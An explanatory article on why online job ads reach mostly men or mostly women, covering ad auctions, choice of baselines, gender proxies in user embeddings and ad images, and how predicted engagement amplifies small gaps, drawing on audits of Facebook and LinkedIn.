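# Gender skew in the delivery of online job ads

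## How a job ad is chosen for a viewer

Gender skew in the delivery of online job ads is a gap between the share of men (or women) among the people who see a job ad and their share of a comparison group, such as all the users the employer was willing to reach. The gap can appear on Facebook and other advertising platforms even when the employer writes a neutral ad and opens it to everyone. The employer sets who may see the ad, but the platform's software determines which of those people see it each time there is room on a user's screen for an ad.

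In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to advertise a real vacancy for a mechanic in the United Kingdom. The group asked Facebook to show the ad to UK adults and, as the human-resources news site HRreview reported, specified no gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw it. Facebook replied that its system is meant to show people "ads they will be most interested in".

### Targeting and delivery

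Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide the advertising process into creation and delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the headline, text and image (together, the creative), describes the audience, and sets a budget. Describing the audience, known as ad targeting, can mean picking a location, an age range or a set of interests, or uploading a list of known contacts. Delivery begins after the platform reviews the ad.

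Targeting defines an ad's eligible audience, the active users who fit the advertiser's description. This audience is usually far bigger than the budget can cover. For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested LinkedIn by uploading lists of up to 955,000 names from North Carolina's voter records. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts, so the longest list gave them an audience of roughly 113,000 people. They spent $50 on each ad. Across LinkedIn and Facebook, every ad got at least 340 impressions (showings), and many got several thousand. Even 5,000 impressions, each to a different person, would have reached fewer than one in twenty of those 113,000 people. The employer has no way to choose which members of the audience see the ad, so the platform has to choose them.

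### One auction

The platform picks by auction. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, set out the steps in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023).

A user opens the app and scrolls towards a spot where an ad will go. The system gathers the ads whose targeting takes in this user: the mechanic vacancy, say, along with ads for running shoes, a phone contract and a game. Not all of them necessarily stay in. Platforms avoid showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, according to Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, and so sometimes disregard a recent winner's bid. The system gives each remaining ad a score, its total value:

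total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click or an application. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take that action. The quality score draws on how often people hide or report the ad and on features such as sensational wording. The ad with the highest total value is shown, which counts as one impression. The process starts again for the next free spot.

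An invented example shows how the middle term, the predicted chance that a user will apply, can decide who sees a job ad. Suppose an employer bids $10 per application and the ad's quality score is worth $0.02. For one user the model predicts a 1.2% chance of applying, so the total value is $0.14. For a second user it predicts 0.8%, so the total value is $0.10. If the strongest competing ad scores $0.12 in both auctions, the first user sees the job ad and the second sees the competing ad, with no sign that there was a vacancy. Both users fit the targeting and the employer values an application from either equally, so the difference of 0.4 percentage points in the predictions decides which ad each one sees.

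Meta's machine-learning models produce the estimated action rate and the quality score. They estimate the action rate from the person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day and past interactions between people and ads. In the older Facebook documentation that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues quote, the action rate described how an ad performed with users in general, and the prediction about the individual was part of a term called "ad quality and relevance". Both versions of the total include a prediction about the individual. LinkedIn also runs an auction that takes predicted engagement into account and, like Facebook, keeps the details of its algorithm secret.

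### Objectives, budgets and automatic bids

What counts as an "action" depends on the objective the advertiser chooses when creating the ad. With a reach objective, the platform tries to show the ad to as many different people in the audience as it can. With a conversion objective, it looks for people who will do something after seeing the ad, such as submitting an application. Other objectives fall in between. The law firm RPC explained in *NGO submits complaints on allegedly discriminatory algorithms for job ads* that the mechanic ad ran for link clicks, so Facebook looked for the people it predicted were most likely to click.

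An employer has good reason to ask for applicants rather than viewers, and Imana and colleagues used conversion objectives in their main tests because they thought real recruiters would probably do the same. But they point out that different demographic groups may click or apply at different rates, in which case a conversion objective can skew delivery without anyone intending it. Predictions about who will click or apply presumably matter less under a reach objective, but the ad still has to outbid others in the auction for each user.

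The employer usually sets a budget, for the day or for the whole campaign, and the platform chooses the bids that go into the formula. Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a guide for developers that the company updated in June 2026, describes the options. Under the simplest strategy, Meta bids automatically to get the cheapest results, raising the bid as needed, and the advertiser has no control over cost. An advertiser can instead set a bid cap, in which case Meta still places the bids but never exceeds the cap. It can also set a cost cap, which is a cost per result that Meta aims for but does not guarantee.

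This is why Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, including the bid. That seems right for automatic bidding but a little too strong when the employer has set a cap. Even then, the same cap applies to every user, and the platform can bid differently for each user within it. Meta does not tell the advertiser what it bid for each user or what each user cost.

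The pacing setting spreads the budget over the campaign, using a multiplier in the auction calculation to speed delivery up or slow it down. The billing event setting is what the advertiser pays for. Meta's *Bidding* lists it separately from the optimisation goal, and the two need not match. In their 2021 tests, Imana and colleagues paid per impression while asking Facebook to find people who would act on the ad.

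### Skew and its baselines

Gender skew is the share of men among an ad's viewers minus the share of men in a stated baseline, or the same calculation for women. The term does not imply that the gap is wrong.

Even the first of those two shares depends on whether one counts impressions or reach, the number of different people who saw the ad. If 50 men see an ad once each and 10 women see it five times each, its audience is half male by impressions but 83% male by reach. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues count reach. Meta counts impressions when it checks its own job ads for skew, and Imana, Shen and colleagues object that a platform could shrink the gap in impressions by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people. Reach is the better measure for job ads because seeing a vacancy for the fifth time is much less useful than seeing it for the first time.

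The choice of baseline can matter more still. Take an ad whose viewers are 60% men, and suppose the following, all of it made up for the purpose:

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | 49% | 11 points towards men |
| Users online while the ad ran | 55% | 5 points towards men |
| Users interested in this kind of work | 60% | none |
| Users qualified for the job | 80% | 20 points towards women |

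The same audience can appear to skew slightly male, clearly male, or female, depending on which of the four baselines it is compared with. None of the baselines is wrong, but each is suited to a different question.

The national population is easy to look up, but it is a poor guide to a platform's users, who may be mostly of one gender. Counting users who are online is fairer to the platform, which cannot show an ad to someone who never opens the app. Meta uses a baseline of this kind, which weights each person in the eligible audience by the number of ads they received over the previous thirty days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each man sees 600 ads in that time and each woman sees 400, the baseline is 60% male, and an ad with 60% of its impressions going to men counts as having no skew.

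In their 2021 paper, Imana and colleagues define their baseline as the people in the targeted audience whom the platform would consider qualified and who are online during the campaign. Outsiders cannot observe the gender make-up of this group, so the researchers run two ads at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs with similar requirements. Both ads then have the same baseline, and any difference in the share of women who see them must have another cause. This design, called a paired-ad audit, measures how far apart the two ads are but not how far either one is from the baseline.

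Interest is the hardest of the four to define. Gupta Wessler, a law firm that represents women truck drivers in a complaint against Facebook, cites a truck-driving ad whose viewers were 6% women, although women were 54% of users interested in job hunting. On that baseline, the skew is 48 percentage points. Facebook could fairly answer that people who want a job don't necessarily want to drive a truck. But if it measured interest in truck driving by who clicks on such ads, the baseline would be close to the prediction used to deliver the ad, and nearly any result could be justified. Critics also expect some departure from an even split. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which describes a test in five European countries with no targeting except by location, states that the testers did not expect equal shares of men and women.

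According to Global Witness, women made up over 40% of Facebook's users. The mechanic ad's audience was 96% men, so its share of men was at least 36 percentage points higher than that of the user base. The gap would probably be near zero only if the audience were compared with people who already work as mechanics or already want to.

### How far occupations divide by gender

Baselines of qualified or interested people differ so much from the general population because men and women still do different work. In the United States, this divide already exists among teenage workers. In 2025, 46.8% of employed women aged 16 to 19 worked in service occupations, compared with 37.6% of employed men the same age, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For sales and office jobs, the figures were 32.9% and 21.6%.

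Among workers of all ages, the largest gender divide is in manual work. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2024 imply that about a third of employed men, but under 8% of employed women, worked outside the professional, managerial, service, sales and office groups. The remaining jobs, which include mechanic and truck driver, are mostly in construction, farming, repair, factory work and transport. Women held about one in six of these jobs, compared with about 57% of jobs in professional occupations and a similar share in service occupations. These broad groups also hide differences within them, because a single group can contain both mostly male and mostly female occupations.

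### What limits on targeting leave alone

Employers could once exclude women from the audience for a job ad on Facebook. Meta now forbids advertisers to target job ads by gender or age, and any location they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles. The ban on gender and age targeting began in the United States with a legal settlement in 2019, and Meta later extended it to Canada and the European Union. These rules widen the eligible audience, but the auction still chooses a few thousand viewers from it with the same formula. Meta acknowledges that outside researchers found its delivery system "may nudge ads to certain groups of people" even under extremely broad targeting. A ban on gender targeting would not have affected the mechanic ad, because Global Witness had not targeted it by gender.

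In such a case, the skew must come from delivery. The three possible sources are proxies for gender and the predictions based on them, the prices of reaching different users, and feedback from past delivery.

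## How a system can act on gender without being told it

A platform can send a job ad mostly to men without any record of its users' gender. It only needs a model whose predictions depend on a proxy for gender, which is information that differs on average between men and women.

Proxies for gender come from both the user and the ad. The user's proxies are the pages they follow, the ads they clicked in the past and the numerical profile that the platform's models learn from this behaviour. The ad's proxies are its image, wording, employer and the web page it links to. These proxies affect delivery in combination. Once a model has learned that people who follow car magazines click on ads with pictures of engines, following a car magazine makes someone more likely to see job ads with such pictures, though not job ads in general.

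### What behaviour reveals

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, measured how well gender can be predicted from Facebook Likes, which are clicks that endorse a page, brand, band or post. They collected the Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States, reduced nearly 56,000 different Likes to 100 summary numbers per person, and fitted a simple statistical model to those numbers. Given one man and one woman picked at random, the model could tell which was which 93% of the time. Even one Like gave better results than chance, and each further Like helped a little less than the one before.

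Few Likes directly reveal a trait. Fewer than 5% of the volunteers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on popular Likes that were only loosely related to sexual orientation. A model probably infers gender in much the same way, by combining many weak signals.

Suppose 70% of men and 30% of women follow a football club, and the same percentages click on ads for power tools and watch videos about car repair. Suppose also that, within each gender, having one of these habits makes the others no more likely. A guess at someone's gender based on one habit would then be right 70% of the time. The table sorts 1,000 men and 1,000 women by how many of the habits they have. The last column assumes that men apply for a certain job 1.2% of the times they see the ad and women 0.8%, whatever their habits.

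| Habits | Men | Women | Share who are men | Average chance of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 343 | 7% | 0.83% |
| One | 189 | 441 | 30% | 0.92% |
| Two | 441 | 189 | 70% | 1.08% |
| All three | 343 | 27 | 93% | 1.17% |

A user with all three habits is a man with 93% probability, though no single habit gets past 70%.

In the auction from the earlier example, the job ad needed a predicted chance above 1% to win. For these users, a model that has the gender field would predict 1.2% for every man and 0.8% for every woman, so only men would see the ad. If the platform deletes the field, the model can still learn the averages in the last column. The ad then goes to everyone with two or three habits, 784 men and 216 women, so the audience is 78% male. With nine habits of the same strength instead of three, it would be 90% male. Real habits overlap, so each one adds less than it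 does here, but platforms have many more of them. Pinterest's ad-ranking models, for example, can draw on thousands of input features, according to *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025).

The model in this example predicts applications and never estimates anyone's gender. The habits improve the prediction only because they carry information about gender. The model relies on habits, so the skew does not affect all women equally. The 216 women with mostly "male" habits see the ad, while 216 men without them do not.

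Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) found a similar unevenness for race in Facebook's "ethnic affinity" profiles, which the company inferred from the content people engaged with. Relative to the population, the profiles labelled more users as African-American in former slave states, because Black users' engagement with cultural content was more distinctive there. Matthew and colleagues conclude that rules against collecting racial data will fail as long as proxies exist.

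### Profiles that no one can edit

A platform could look through a list of named habits and remove the most gendered ones, but it cannot do this with an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each user, and users who behave alike get similar numbers. None of the numbers has a label, so there is no gender entry to delete.

Meta's engineers describe one such system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They train a model to predict clicks on ads, with one branch that uses only information about the user and another that uses only information about the ad. The user branch outputs the embedding, which Meta recomputes every day. In *Async Learned User Embeddings for Ads Delivery Optimization* (2024), Meta's engineers fed embeddings into the models that rank ads and used similarities between users to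 fetch up to 1,500 additional candidate ads for each person. Proxies can therefore affect which ads enter a user's auction as well as which ad wins it. *COFFEE* (Roychowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a user's history of ad impressions was a better source for Meta's ranking models than a history of the content they had viewed.

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) tested whether embeddings contain information about gender. They trained recommendation models on what 6,040 people had watched and what 8,663 people had listened to, without giving the models anyone's gender. They then trained a separate model to predict gender from the embeddings. It scored about 70% for films and 67% for music, on a measure where random guessing would score 50%.

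The same researchers then tried to remove the gender information. During training, they attached a component that predicted gender from the embedding, and adjusted the embedding to make those predictions fail. The separate model's accuracy dropped to 57% for films and 53% for music, and the quality of the recommendations fell by about 2% and 3%. Gender information can therefore be removed with a modest loss of quality, but unlike deleting a field, this method requires users' gender during training to check the predictions. The datasets were also small and public, and an advertising platform's embeddings draw on far more kinds of behaviour.

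The ads people receive also reveal their gender. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) examines over 435,000 ad impressions that 891 Australian Facebook users saw between 2021 and 2023 and shared for the study. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model guessed each person's gender from the content of the ads alone, with 59% accuracy from a single browsing session and 75% from a person's whole history. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right about 64% of the time, which makes the 75% less impressive. Advertisers' own targeting also explains some of the pattern. Still, the higher accuracy with a full history is what one would expect if each ad carries a little information about gender.

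### A tool rebuilt without gender

The 2019 settlement that ended gender targeting for US job ads also changed a targeting tool called Lookalike Audiences, which created a good test of what deleting gender achieves. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and the tool finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. Facebook agreed that, for housing, job and credit ads, the tool would stop considering age, gender, zip code, relationship status, school, religious and political views, and the profile field for whom a user is interested in. It called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

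In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared Lookalike audiences with Special Ad audiences, which are built without gender and certain other fields. They used New York voter records to make lists of 10,000 people, ranging from all women to all men. They gave each list to both tools and showed the resulting audiences the same generic ad for Google search. With the all-women list, the people the ad reached were 96.1% women in the Lookalike audience and 91.2% women in the Special Ad audience. With the all-men list, they were over 99% and over 95% men. Removing gender and the other fields therefore changed the share by only about five percentage points.

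These figures describe the people who saw the ads, so they include any skew that delivery added. For instance, a list that was half men led to a Lookalike audience whose viewers were about 70% men. Skew from delivery should not affect the comparison between the two tools much, because both tools' ads went through the same delivery system.

The researchers also simulated an employer, in this case Facebook, looking for people like its current staff. They generated every @fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @, over 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They built one Special Ad audience from these employees and another from 11,000 users matched to random phone numbers, then showed both audiences a general job-search ad. Men made up 88% of viewers in the employee-based audience and 54% in the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% and 15%, respectively.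 An employer who believed the tool had removed gender would have ended up advertising mostly to young men.

The content of the ad could add to the skew. When the researchers advertised different jobs to the audience built from random users, women made up 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket work, and men made up 66% of those who saw an ad for work in artificial intelligence.

Sapiezynski and colleagues think the tool probably worked as promised, and they do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. They think the bias is a natural result of having many inputs that correlate with gender. They see the same problem in a rule that the US housing department proposed in August 2019, which would have protected companies whose models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics. In the table above, three habits together are nearly a close substitute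 for gender, although no single habit is.

Special Ad Audiences was a targeting tool, not part of delivery. But it did a similar job, selecting users by their resemblance to others, and there is no obvious reason why removing gender from a delivery model would work better.

Some platforms use gender itself, so they do not need proxies. Pinterest's ad-ranking models use past engagement and demographic features, which normally include gender, and *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) also lists user demographics among its inputs. Facebook's Lookalike tool used gender until the settlement, and Meta made an admission about its use of gender data in the European cases. Using gender data may not improve predictions much, though. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) found that adding attributes such as gender did not always make a recommendation system more accurate,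 even when it made those attributes easier to detect in the recommendations.

### What the ad itself gives away

The ad's side of the match is easier for outsiders to study, because an advertiser can change one part of an ad and keep the rest the same. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*.

The researchers needed audiences that were unrelated to gender and did not overlap, so that their own ads would not compete with one another. They generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each. They limited the ads to adults in the United States and repeated some of the tests on all adult US users. The ads in each experiment ran at the same time with the same budget, usually $20 a day for about six hours. Equal budgets mattered because a separate experiment had shown that budget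 alone can change the share of men who see an ad. For most ads, the researchers asked Facebook to optimize for link clicks. Every two minutes, they collected Facebook's count of the men and women each ad had reached.

The researchers first ran an ad about bodybuilding, which they expected to appeal mostly to men, and one about cosmetics, which they expected to appeal mostly to women. On average, over 75% of the people the bodybuilding ad reached were men, and over 90% of the people the cosmetics ad reached were women.

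To find out which part of the ads caused the skew, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a blank white image and a link. The audience was 48% men for the ad linking to bodybuilding.com and 40% men for the one linking to the magazine site elle.com, so the destination alone made some difference. Restoring the headline and text changed little. The full skew returned when the image was restored, and adding the words to the image made no significant difference.

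The text had some effect when it didn't match the image. An ad with cosmetics text and a bodybuilding image reached nearly equal numbers of men and women, while an ad with bodybuilding text and a cosmetics image still went mostly to women. Both ads had a weaker skew than ads whose text and image matched.

### Reactions or automatic classification

The skew was there from the start of each run, before viewers had had much chance to respond. This timing does not fit the explanation that Facebook learns from an ad's first viewers, for example by showing the bodybuilding ad to more men if men click on it more often than women do.

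The researchers then swapped the images while the ads were running, more than six hours after the ads had started. The gender mix of each ad's new viewers soon reversed almost completely, but men's and women's click rates did not change enough to explain the reversal.

The researchers' last test used images that people could not see. They picked five pictures they thought would appeal to men and five they thought would appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was about 98% transparent. The copies looked blank against a white background, but the files still contained the picture data. The researchers did not make the copies fully transparent because Facebook treated such images as duplicates and refused them. They also had to set the ads to aim for reach instead of clicks, because under the click setting Facebook adjusted the contrast and the pictures became visible. They showed the ads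 to themselves first to check that they appeared as white squares.

The visible and invisible pictures ran alongside five truly blank ones, all with the same headline, text and link. In the phone-number audiences, men made up about 43% of the people reached by ads with masculine pictures and about 39% of those reached by ads with feminine pictures. When the researchers opened the ads to all US adults, the figures were about 58% and 44%. The invisible pictures produced the same pattern, with no statistically significant difference from the visible ones.

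This difference in delivery is strong evidence that software classified the images. Viewers cannot respond differently to two white squares, and all the ads faced the same competition for the same users, so the difference had to come from the image data. The result also shows that content can skew delivery even when an advertiser asks only for reach, although the gap was much smaller than between the full bodybuilding and cosmetics ads. Those ads used different pictures, different links and a different objective, so it is hard to know which of these explains the smaller gap.

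The experiment does not show how the classification works. Facebook's software may have recognised objects such as weights or lipstick, or picked up visual patterns that have no name. It had presumably learned which users to match with them from people's reactions to earlier ads, so the skew probably still comes from human behaviour, though not that of the people who saw these ads.

These results describe Facebook in 2019, and Meta has changed its ad models since. Later work supports the broader finding that content and optimisation can skew delivery, though none of it repeats the invisible-image test. *Into the Unknown* (2026) followed an agency's real ad campaigns, which were meant to reach people equitably. Over 31 weeks, a campaign optimised for clicks consistently skewed towards users labelled male, while one optimised for conversions had no consistent skew. The researchers could not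 isolate the cause, so their results are evidence that skew persists, but not that images cause it. The best later evidence on images comes from a 2022 study of the people pictured in ads.

### The people in the picture

Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, bought 100 stock photos of people, balanced by age, gender and race (Black or white). They put each photo into the same ad for a guide to careers in project management and ran the ads on Facebook for 24 hours, targeting equal numbers of men and women drawn from Florida and North Carolina voter records.

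Pictures of children reached the highest share of women, at 59% of viewers, compared with 48% to 52% for pictures of teenagers and adults. Pictures of women did not reach more women overall. The researchers attribute this partly to men over 55, who received a disproportionate share of the ads showing younger women. Men made up 57% of viewers for pictures of teenage women, for example. When the researchers limited the audience to people aged 45 or younger, a picture of a woman raised the share of women among viewers by about 8 percentage points.

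Stock photos also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, any of which could affect delivery. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used an image-generating program to make artificial faces, varying the apparent gender, age or race of the same "person" while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as they could. Showing a woman's face instead of a man's raised the share of women in the ad's audience by about 14 percentage points. The control was imperfect, because making a face look female also tended to give it a bigger smile.

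Employers cannot target job ads at women, and showing a woman in the picture may not correct a skew in who sees the ad. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with ads for 11 occupations, placing artificial adult faces on backgrounds that suited each job. Averaged over all the jobs, showing a woman instead of a man changed the share of women among viewers by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of job still made a large difference. Showing a Black face, however, raised the share of Black viewers by about 10 percentage points.

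The test used only 44 combinations of job and face, so it could have missed a small gender effect. But it gives employers little reason to expect that changing the person in the picture will fix a gender skew in delivery. Perhaps the background and the link to job listings already gave Facebook's models enough information about the ad that the face added little, though the experiment did not test this.

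When Gizmodo asked about the study, a Meta spokesperson called the issue an industry-wide concern and said the company was "building technology designed to help address these issues".

*Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) cites earlier research in which the people shown on recruitment websites affected who intended to apply. A picture of a woman in a job ad may therefore encourage women who see the ad to apply, even if the system does not show the ad to more women.

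## How predicted engagement turns small differences into large ones

Proxies for gender influence who sees a job ad largely through the estimated action rate, the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants. A platform's models learn to predict this from how people responded to earlier ads. If men clicked a little more often than women on past ads for mechanics, the models will predict a slightly lower rate for a woman than for a man. The auction can then turn that small gap into an almost entirely male audience.

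### Learning from past showings

Each time a platform shows an ad, it can store what it knew about the user, the ad and the setting, along with a label of 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. For an employer who wants applications, the label records whether the user applied. *ML-DCN* (2026), which describes Pinterest's ad models, defines the click-through rate as the probability that a user clicks an ad, given that they have seen it. The data on how people respond to an ad therefore includes only people who saw it.

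Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *LLaTTE* that Meta's predictions also draw on users' demographics and devices, besides the behaviour and ad content described earlier. In most of their experiments, they trained each version of the model on 30 billion examples sampled from live traffic.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for bad predictions. If the model predicts a chance p of a click, the penalty is −log p when the user clicks and −log(1 − p) when the user does not. Suppose the records contain 1,000 showings that look identical to the model, and 16 of them led to a click. The total penalty is:

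−16 log p − 984 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 16/1,000, or 1.6%, so the best prediction is the past click rate of similar showings. If showings are similar mainly because the users have habits more common among women, the best prediction will be close to women's past click rate.

A model can divide people more finely when it has more clicks to learn from. Meta (2025) called clicks and conversions "very sparse" among the billions of interactions between users and ads each day. Applications are rarer than clicks, so a model that predicts applications probably has to rely more on broad patterns.

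### Ads with no history

A new job ad hasn't been shown to anyone, so the model has no reactions to it to learn from. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. To get around it, software turns the ad's words and pictures into an embedding, and the model can apply what it learned from reactions to ads with similar embeddings. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), features based on content are especially helpful for new ads and for advertisers with little history. Pinterest's models also use the advertiser's identity, so a known employer's earlier ads can affect the predictions for its new ones.

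Suppose a garage is advertising a mechanic job for the first time. The platform has already shown other garages' ads for mechanic jobs 100,000 times to men and 100,000 times to women, and men clicked 2,000 times and women 1,600 times. If nothing else in the data separates these users, the model will predict a 2.0% chance of a click for every man and 1.6% for every woman before anyone has seen the new ad.

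One of those women is a trained mechanic who would apply as soon as she saw the vacancy. The prediction for her is also 1.6%, because it is based on how other women responded to other garages' ads. Using other people's responses in this way would also explain why the skew in *Discrimination through optimization* appeared from the start of each run.

### From a gap of a quarter to an audience of men

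Suppose the garage bids $2 per click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 4.0 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 3.2 cents in an auction for a woman's. The value of the best rival ad varies from one auction to the next, and in this example it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 3.6 cents and a standard deviation of 0.4 cents.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
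| Predicted chance of a click | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Value of the garage's ad | 4.0 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Compared with the average best rival | 1 standard deviation above | 1 standard deviation below |
| Auctions the ad wins | 84% | 16% |

If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online and the platform runs one auction for each person, about 840 men and 160 women see the ad. Predicted engagement is only a quarter higher for men than for women, but more than five times as many men see the ad.

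The gap grows because the ad with the highest value wins the slot, however narrow its lead. Against a single rival worth exactly 3.6 cents, the garage's ad would win every auction for a man and none for a woman. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) discusses an alternative in which each ad's chance of appearing is proportional to its value. Under that rule, the garage's ad would appear in 53% of the auctions for men and 47% of those for women.

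Chawla and Jagadeesan also looked for this effect in data from Yahoo's search-ad auctions. They compared pairs of users who had attracted similar bids from many of the same advertisers. Awarding each slot to the highest bid often gave the two users very different ads, even when the bids were almost identical. This is good evidence that auctions amplify small differences in practice, but the test compared similar users in general and did not measure gender skew.

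The garage example assumes that the bid is the same for everyone, the budget does not run out, rivals value men and women equally, all men get one prediction, and all women get another. The spread of the rivals' values also matters a great deal, as shown in the next table, where only the standard deviation changes.

| Standard deviation of the best rival | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men among viewers |
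|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.4 cents | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.8 cents | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.6 cents | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The more rivals vary in strength, the fewer auctions the gap of 0.8 cents decides. Differences among users have the same effect. If the ad's value varied among men and among women with a standard deviation of 0.8 cents, and rivals still varied by 0.4 cents, men would make up 67% of viewers. Real auctions have both kinds of variation, so a gap of a quarter in the average predictions could produce an audience with a much smaller share of men than 84%.

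The size of the skew also depends on the bid. If the garage bid $1.60 instead of $2, its ad would win 16% of auctions for men but under 0.5% of those for women, so 97% of viewers would be men. At $2.50, it would win nearly every auction for a man and 84% of those for women, and the share of men would fall to 54%. An ad that seldom wins reaches mostly the people with the highest predicted engagement. A small employer whose budget leads the platform to bid low could therefore get a more skewed audience than a large one advertising the same job.

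### When women really do click less

The garage's audience would be 84% male even if the predictions were exactly right. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*. A platform gains from showing an ad when the bid multiplied by the chance of a click is more than the slot would otherwise earn. If the slot is worth the same for every viewer, the minimum chance of a click is also the same for everyone. For the garage, this cutoff is on average 3.6 cents divided by $2, or 1.8%, which falls between the predictions for women and men.

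In their simulations, Baumann and colleagues assumed accurate predictions, and skew still appeared when men and women had different base rates (the proportion of a group interested in an ad). A single cutoff treats two people with the same prediction alike, but it selects different shares of two groups whose predictions differ.

Better information about individuals would reduce the skew in the garage example without removing it. A model that could identify exactly who will click would find 20 people among the 1,000 men and 16 among the 1,000 women. The ad would be worth the full $2 for each of them and nothing for everyone else, so those 36 people would be the whole audience, and 56% of them would be men. This remaining skew comes from the difference in base rates. The rest of the original skew, from 56% to 84%, arises because the cruder model gives every woman the same prediction, the average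 for women.

A model can also predict clicks accurately when the employer actually wants applications. Suppose 5% of men who click on the garage's ad go on to apply, compared with 6.25% of women. Then one showing in a thousand leads to an application for either gender, and an employer who wants applicants has no reason to favor men. But if the garage has asked for clicks, the ad still goes mostly to men.

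Accurate predictions do not by themselves make the skew acceptable. Meta acknowledges that people's behaviour can reflect past injustice, and that fixing errors in its models would not necessarily remove the resulting differences. It gives the example of women who express less interest in physics careers because they have fewer role models in physics. A platform can reasonably argue that showing people ads they are likely to click on is useful to them, but this argument is weaker for job ads than for shoe ads, because someone who never sees a vacancy may lose the chance of a job.

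### When the model is wrong about women

The model might predict that 1.6% of women would click on the garage's ad when the true rate is 2.0%, the same as for men. The audience would again be 84% male, but this time because the prediction was wrong. Meta accepts that its models could underestimate a demographic group's interest in a type of ad and so show that group too few of those ads. It uses a tool called Fairness Flow to look for such problems.

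One possible cause is where earlier ads appeared. People are less likely to click on ads further down a feed. If women tended to see mechanic ads lower down, a model could wrongly attribute the effect of position to a lack of interest. *CADET* (Pardoe, Daftary and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn's click model accounts for position by making separate predictions for the first four places in the feed and for the places below them.

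Errors about one group can be hard to spot in a model that looks accurate overall. A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that ads given a 2% chance of a click are clicked about 2% of the times they are shown. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for multicalibration, a stricter standard that also requires predictions to match outcomes within many overlapping groups. The method searches for combinations of user features where predictions are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats until further corrections stop helping. Meta has used it on hundreds of models. In one set of more than 120, it improved a standard measure of prediction error for 89%, so errors of this kind seem to be common, though the figure does not show how many concerned gender.

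Correcting a model's errors can increase skew. In the earlier example, men click at 2.0% and women at 1.6%. A crude model that predicted 1.8% for everybody would be right on average, but too low for men and too high for women. The garage's ad would be worth 3.6 cents in every auction, win half of them, and reach equal numbers of men and women. If the model instead predicted each gender's rate correctly, the audience would be 84% male.

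### When the average is right but the individual is not

The trained mechanic would lose out even if 1.6% were exactly the right average for women. Her own chance of clicking might be 50%, which would make the ad worth $1 in an auction for her attention, far more than any likely rival bid. The model predicts 1.6% for her, so she has a 16% chance of seeing the ad in any one auction. Comparing predictions with clicks separately for men and women would not reveal this error.

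The model could use her past behaviour to correct the mistake, as it did for the women with mostly "male" habits in the earlier example. But it has little relevant data on a woman who uses Facebook only to talk to relatives, or who has just finished her training. The model will also overestimate some men's interest, but the only harm to them is seeing an ad they do not want.

An outsider cannot tell from the audience alone whether women are less interested, whether the model underestimates their interest, or whether it has missed particular women. Distinguishing these would require knowing how women who did not see the ad would have responded to it. Baumann and colleagues chose simulation because outside researchers cannot measure this. A platform could learn much more by showing a job ad to a random sample of eligible users and comparing their clicks and applications with the model's predictions.

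### What the platforms have published

Meta says that its main current model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), learns from people's responses to both ads and ordinary posts. Its inputs include age, location, and the ad's format and creative. GEM passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly, and Meta keeps training it on new data. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM now trains on several thousand of the latest chips, and the computation used to train it has quadrupled in twelve months.

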